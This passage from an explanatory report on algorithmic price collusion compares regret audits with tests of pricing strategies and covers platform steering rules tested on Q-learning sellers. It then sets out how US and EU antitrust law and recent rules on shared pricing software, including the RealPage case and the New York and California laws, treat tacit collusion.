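Hartline and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of costs by investigating each market. Outside suppliers of pricing software could also record the costs that sellers enter. The audit is a fixed rule that every seller must meet, and investigating costs would make it less simple.

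### How the audit compares with tests of strategies

The audit considers profits one period at a time, so it does not ask why a price is high. In the two-price game, a firm that charges the high price under grim trigger has the same regret as one whose program never learned the benefits of undercutting. Tests of strategies can tell these two firms apart, but they need more access:

| Test | Access needed | Both play grim trigger | Both always charge high |
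|---|---|---|---|
| Forced price cut | Control of one program and a way to observe the response | Cut loses money | Cut makes money |
| Exact best reply | Rival's frozen policy and a model of demand | No better strategy | Better strategy exists |
| Courthoud's retraining | One program that can relearn while its rivals stay frozen | No better strategy | Better strategy exists |
| Regret audit | One seller's records and a range of plausible costs | Fails | Fails |

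Re-matching frozen programs with unfamiliar rivals shows whether high prices depend on a particular partner. The test requires copies of programs from several markets.

A regulator concerned about what customers pay would prefer the regret audit because it covers both causes of high prices. A court that needs proof of a reward-punishment scheme would need one of the other tests. The regret audit can penalise sellers who do customers no harm, because pricing too low also produces regret. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers with poorly performing algorithms would fail the audit, arguing that good ones are easy to obtain.

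### Platforms that steer customers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can change sellers' incentives without inspecting their programs. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studied a rule under which a platform shows customers only the cheapest products. Undercutting then attracts more customers, but customers have less choice. In theory, customers benefit if the sellers compete and the platform shows more than about 37% of the products. If the sellers collude perfectly, customers lose, because prices don't fall enough to make up for the missing products.

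Johnson and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of Q-learners that saw each other's past prices, with a discount factor of 0.95:

| | More distinct products | Closer substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Q-learners' price without steering | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Monopoly price | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Price change if customers see only one product | −7% | −8% |
| Change in customer surplus | −7% | +35% |

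Steering lowered prices by a similar percentage in both markets, but customers gained only where the products were close substitutes, so that having less choice did them little harm. The team then tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades, with 70% of customers seeing only one product. Customer surplus rose in 83% of combinations when the products were close substitutes, but in only 13% when they were more distinct.

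A second rule also rewards a seller in later periods for cutting its price. The platform shows only one seller, initially the cheapest. That seller keeps its place as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

Suppose two colluding sellers share a monopoly profit of 10 per period by taking turns in that place, for an average of 5 each. If one cuts its price slightly, it wins the place and earns almost 10. From the next period on, it can keep the place by charging no more than the margin. A rival would then need a negative price to undercut it by more than the margin, so the other seller cannot punish the cut by taking the place back. If the seller still earns at least 5 per period at this price, leaving the arrangement pays, however patient the sellers are.

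With this rule, the Q-learners' prices fell substantially further, and customer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) conclude that a platform may need rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules make it harder for programs to take turns and share profits.

Unequal treatment has drawbacks. A seller can keep its place even when a rival is slightly cheaper, and customers see only one product. Brero and colleagues (2022) agree that the rules work against collusion but criticise them for restricting choice, and they report better results when the platform learns its own rule. A platform might not want to adopt such rules, because lower prices may not raise its profit, depending on how it charges sellers.

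A platform could also make sellers update their prices at random times. That would break up coupling between memoryless learners, but programs that saw their rival's current price kept prices high even when they updated separately.

### Why the law usually permits tacit collusion

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts interpret this as requiring an agreement. Firms that keep prices high merely by watching and anticipating one another do not violate Section 1. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

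The main reason is practical. In a 1988 appeals court decision, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions. Courts can infer an agreement from similar prices together with other evidence, but Harrington finds that successful cases almost always include evidence of communication. Programs that learn separately do not communicate in this sense, so Harrington concludes that their owners are probably not liable.

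Harrington suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could instead act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that existing antitrust law can reach tacit collusion by algorithms. Courts permit tacit collusion between people because they see no way to ban it without frequent errors, and Sethi argues that this reasoning does not apply to algorithms.

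Being able to inspect a program makes a ban more practical, but a court would still have to decide what to look for. If the ban covered only strategies that are best replies to each other, it would miss nearly all the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined, even though those learners charged high prices on average.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and "concerted practices", which can involve looser coordination. But the Court of Justice has long held that firms may adapt to their competitors' conduct if they do so independently, without direct or indirect contact. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, sees a gap in Article 101 where self-learning programs coordinate prices without human input or an explicit agreement.

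### Rules for shared pricing software

Recent US measures deal mainly with competitors that use the same software or pool their data. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. According to the department, landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data once it was at least a year old. The case does not cover landlords whose programs learn separately and share no data.

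Harrington has also developed a test for whether competitors have agreed to adopt the same supplier's algorithm. According to Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, such an agreement should cause the algorithm's prices to rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should charge more on average than other firms. Prices that rise with adoption would be weak evidence of an agreement between firms that use separate programs. At German petrol stations, margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations had adopted pricing software, but no one has shown that the stations had an agreement.

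In October 2025, New York passed a law covering software that collects information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. Both landlords who use such software and companies that supply it can be liable. The law does not cover a program that learns only from one landlord's own rents and vacancies.

California's AB 325, also enacted in October 2025, covers all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitor data to influence prices. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the person doing so coerces someone else into adopting its recommended prices. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint does not have to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

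The California definition is not limited to confidential data, so it could cover two sellers that run separate copies of the same program and track each other's public prices. Those sellers would be liable only if there was also a conspiracy or coercion. Blind and memoryless learners use no competitor data, so they appear to fall outside the definition even if they settle on the monopoly price.
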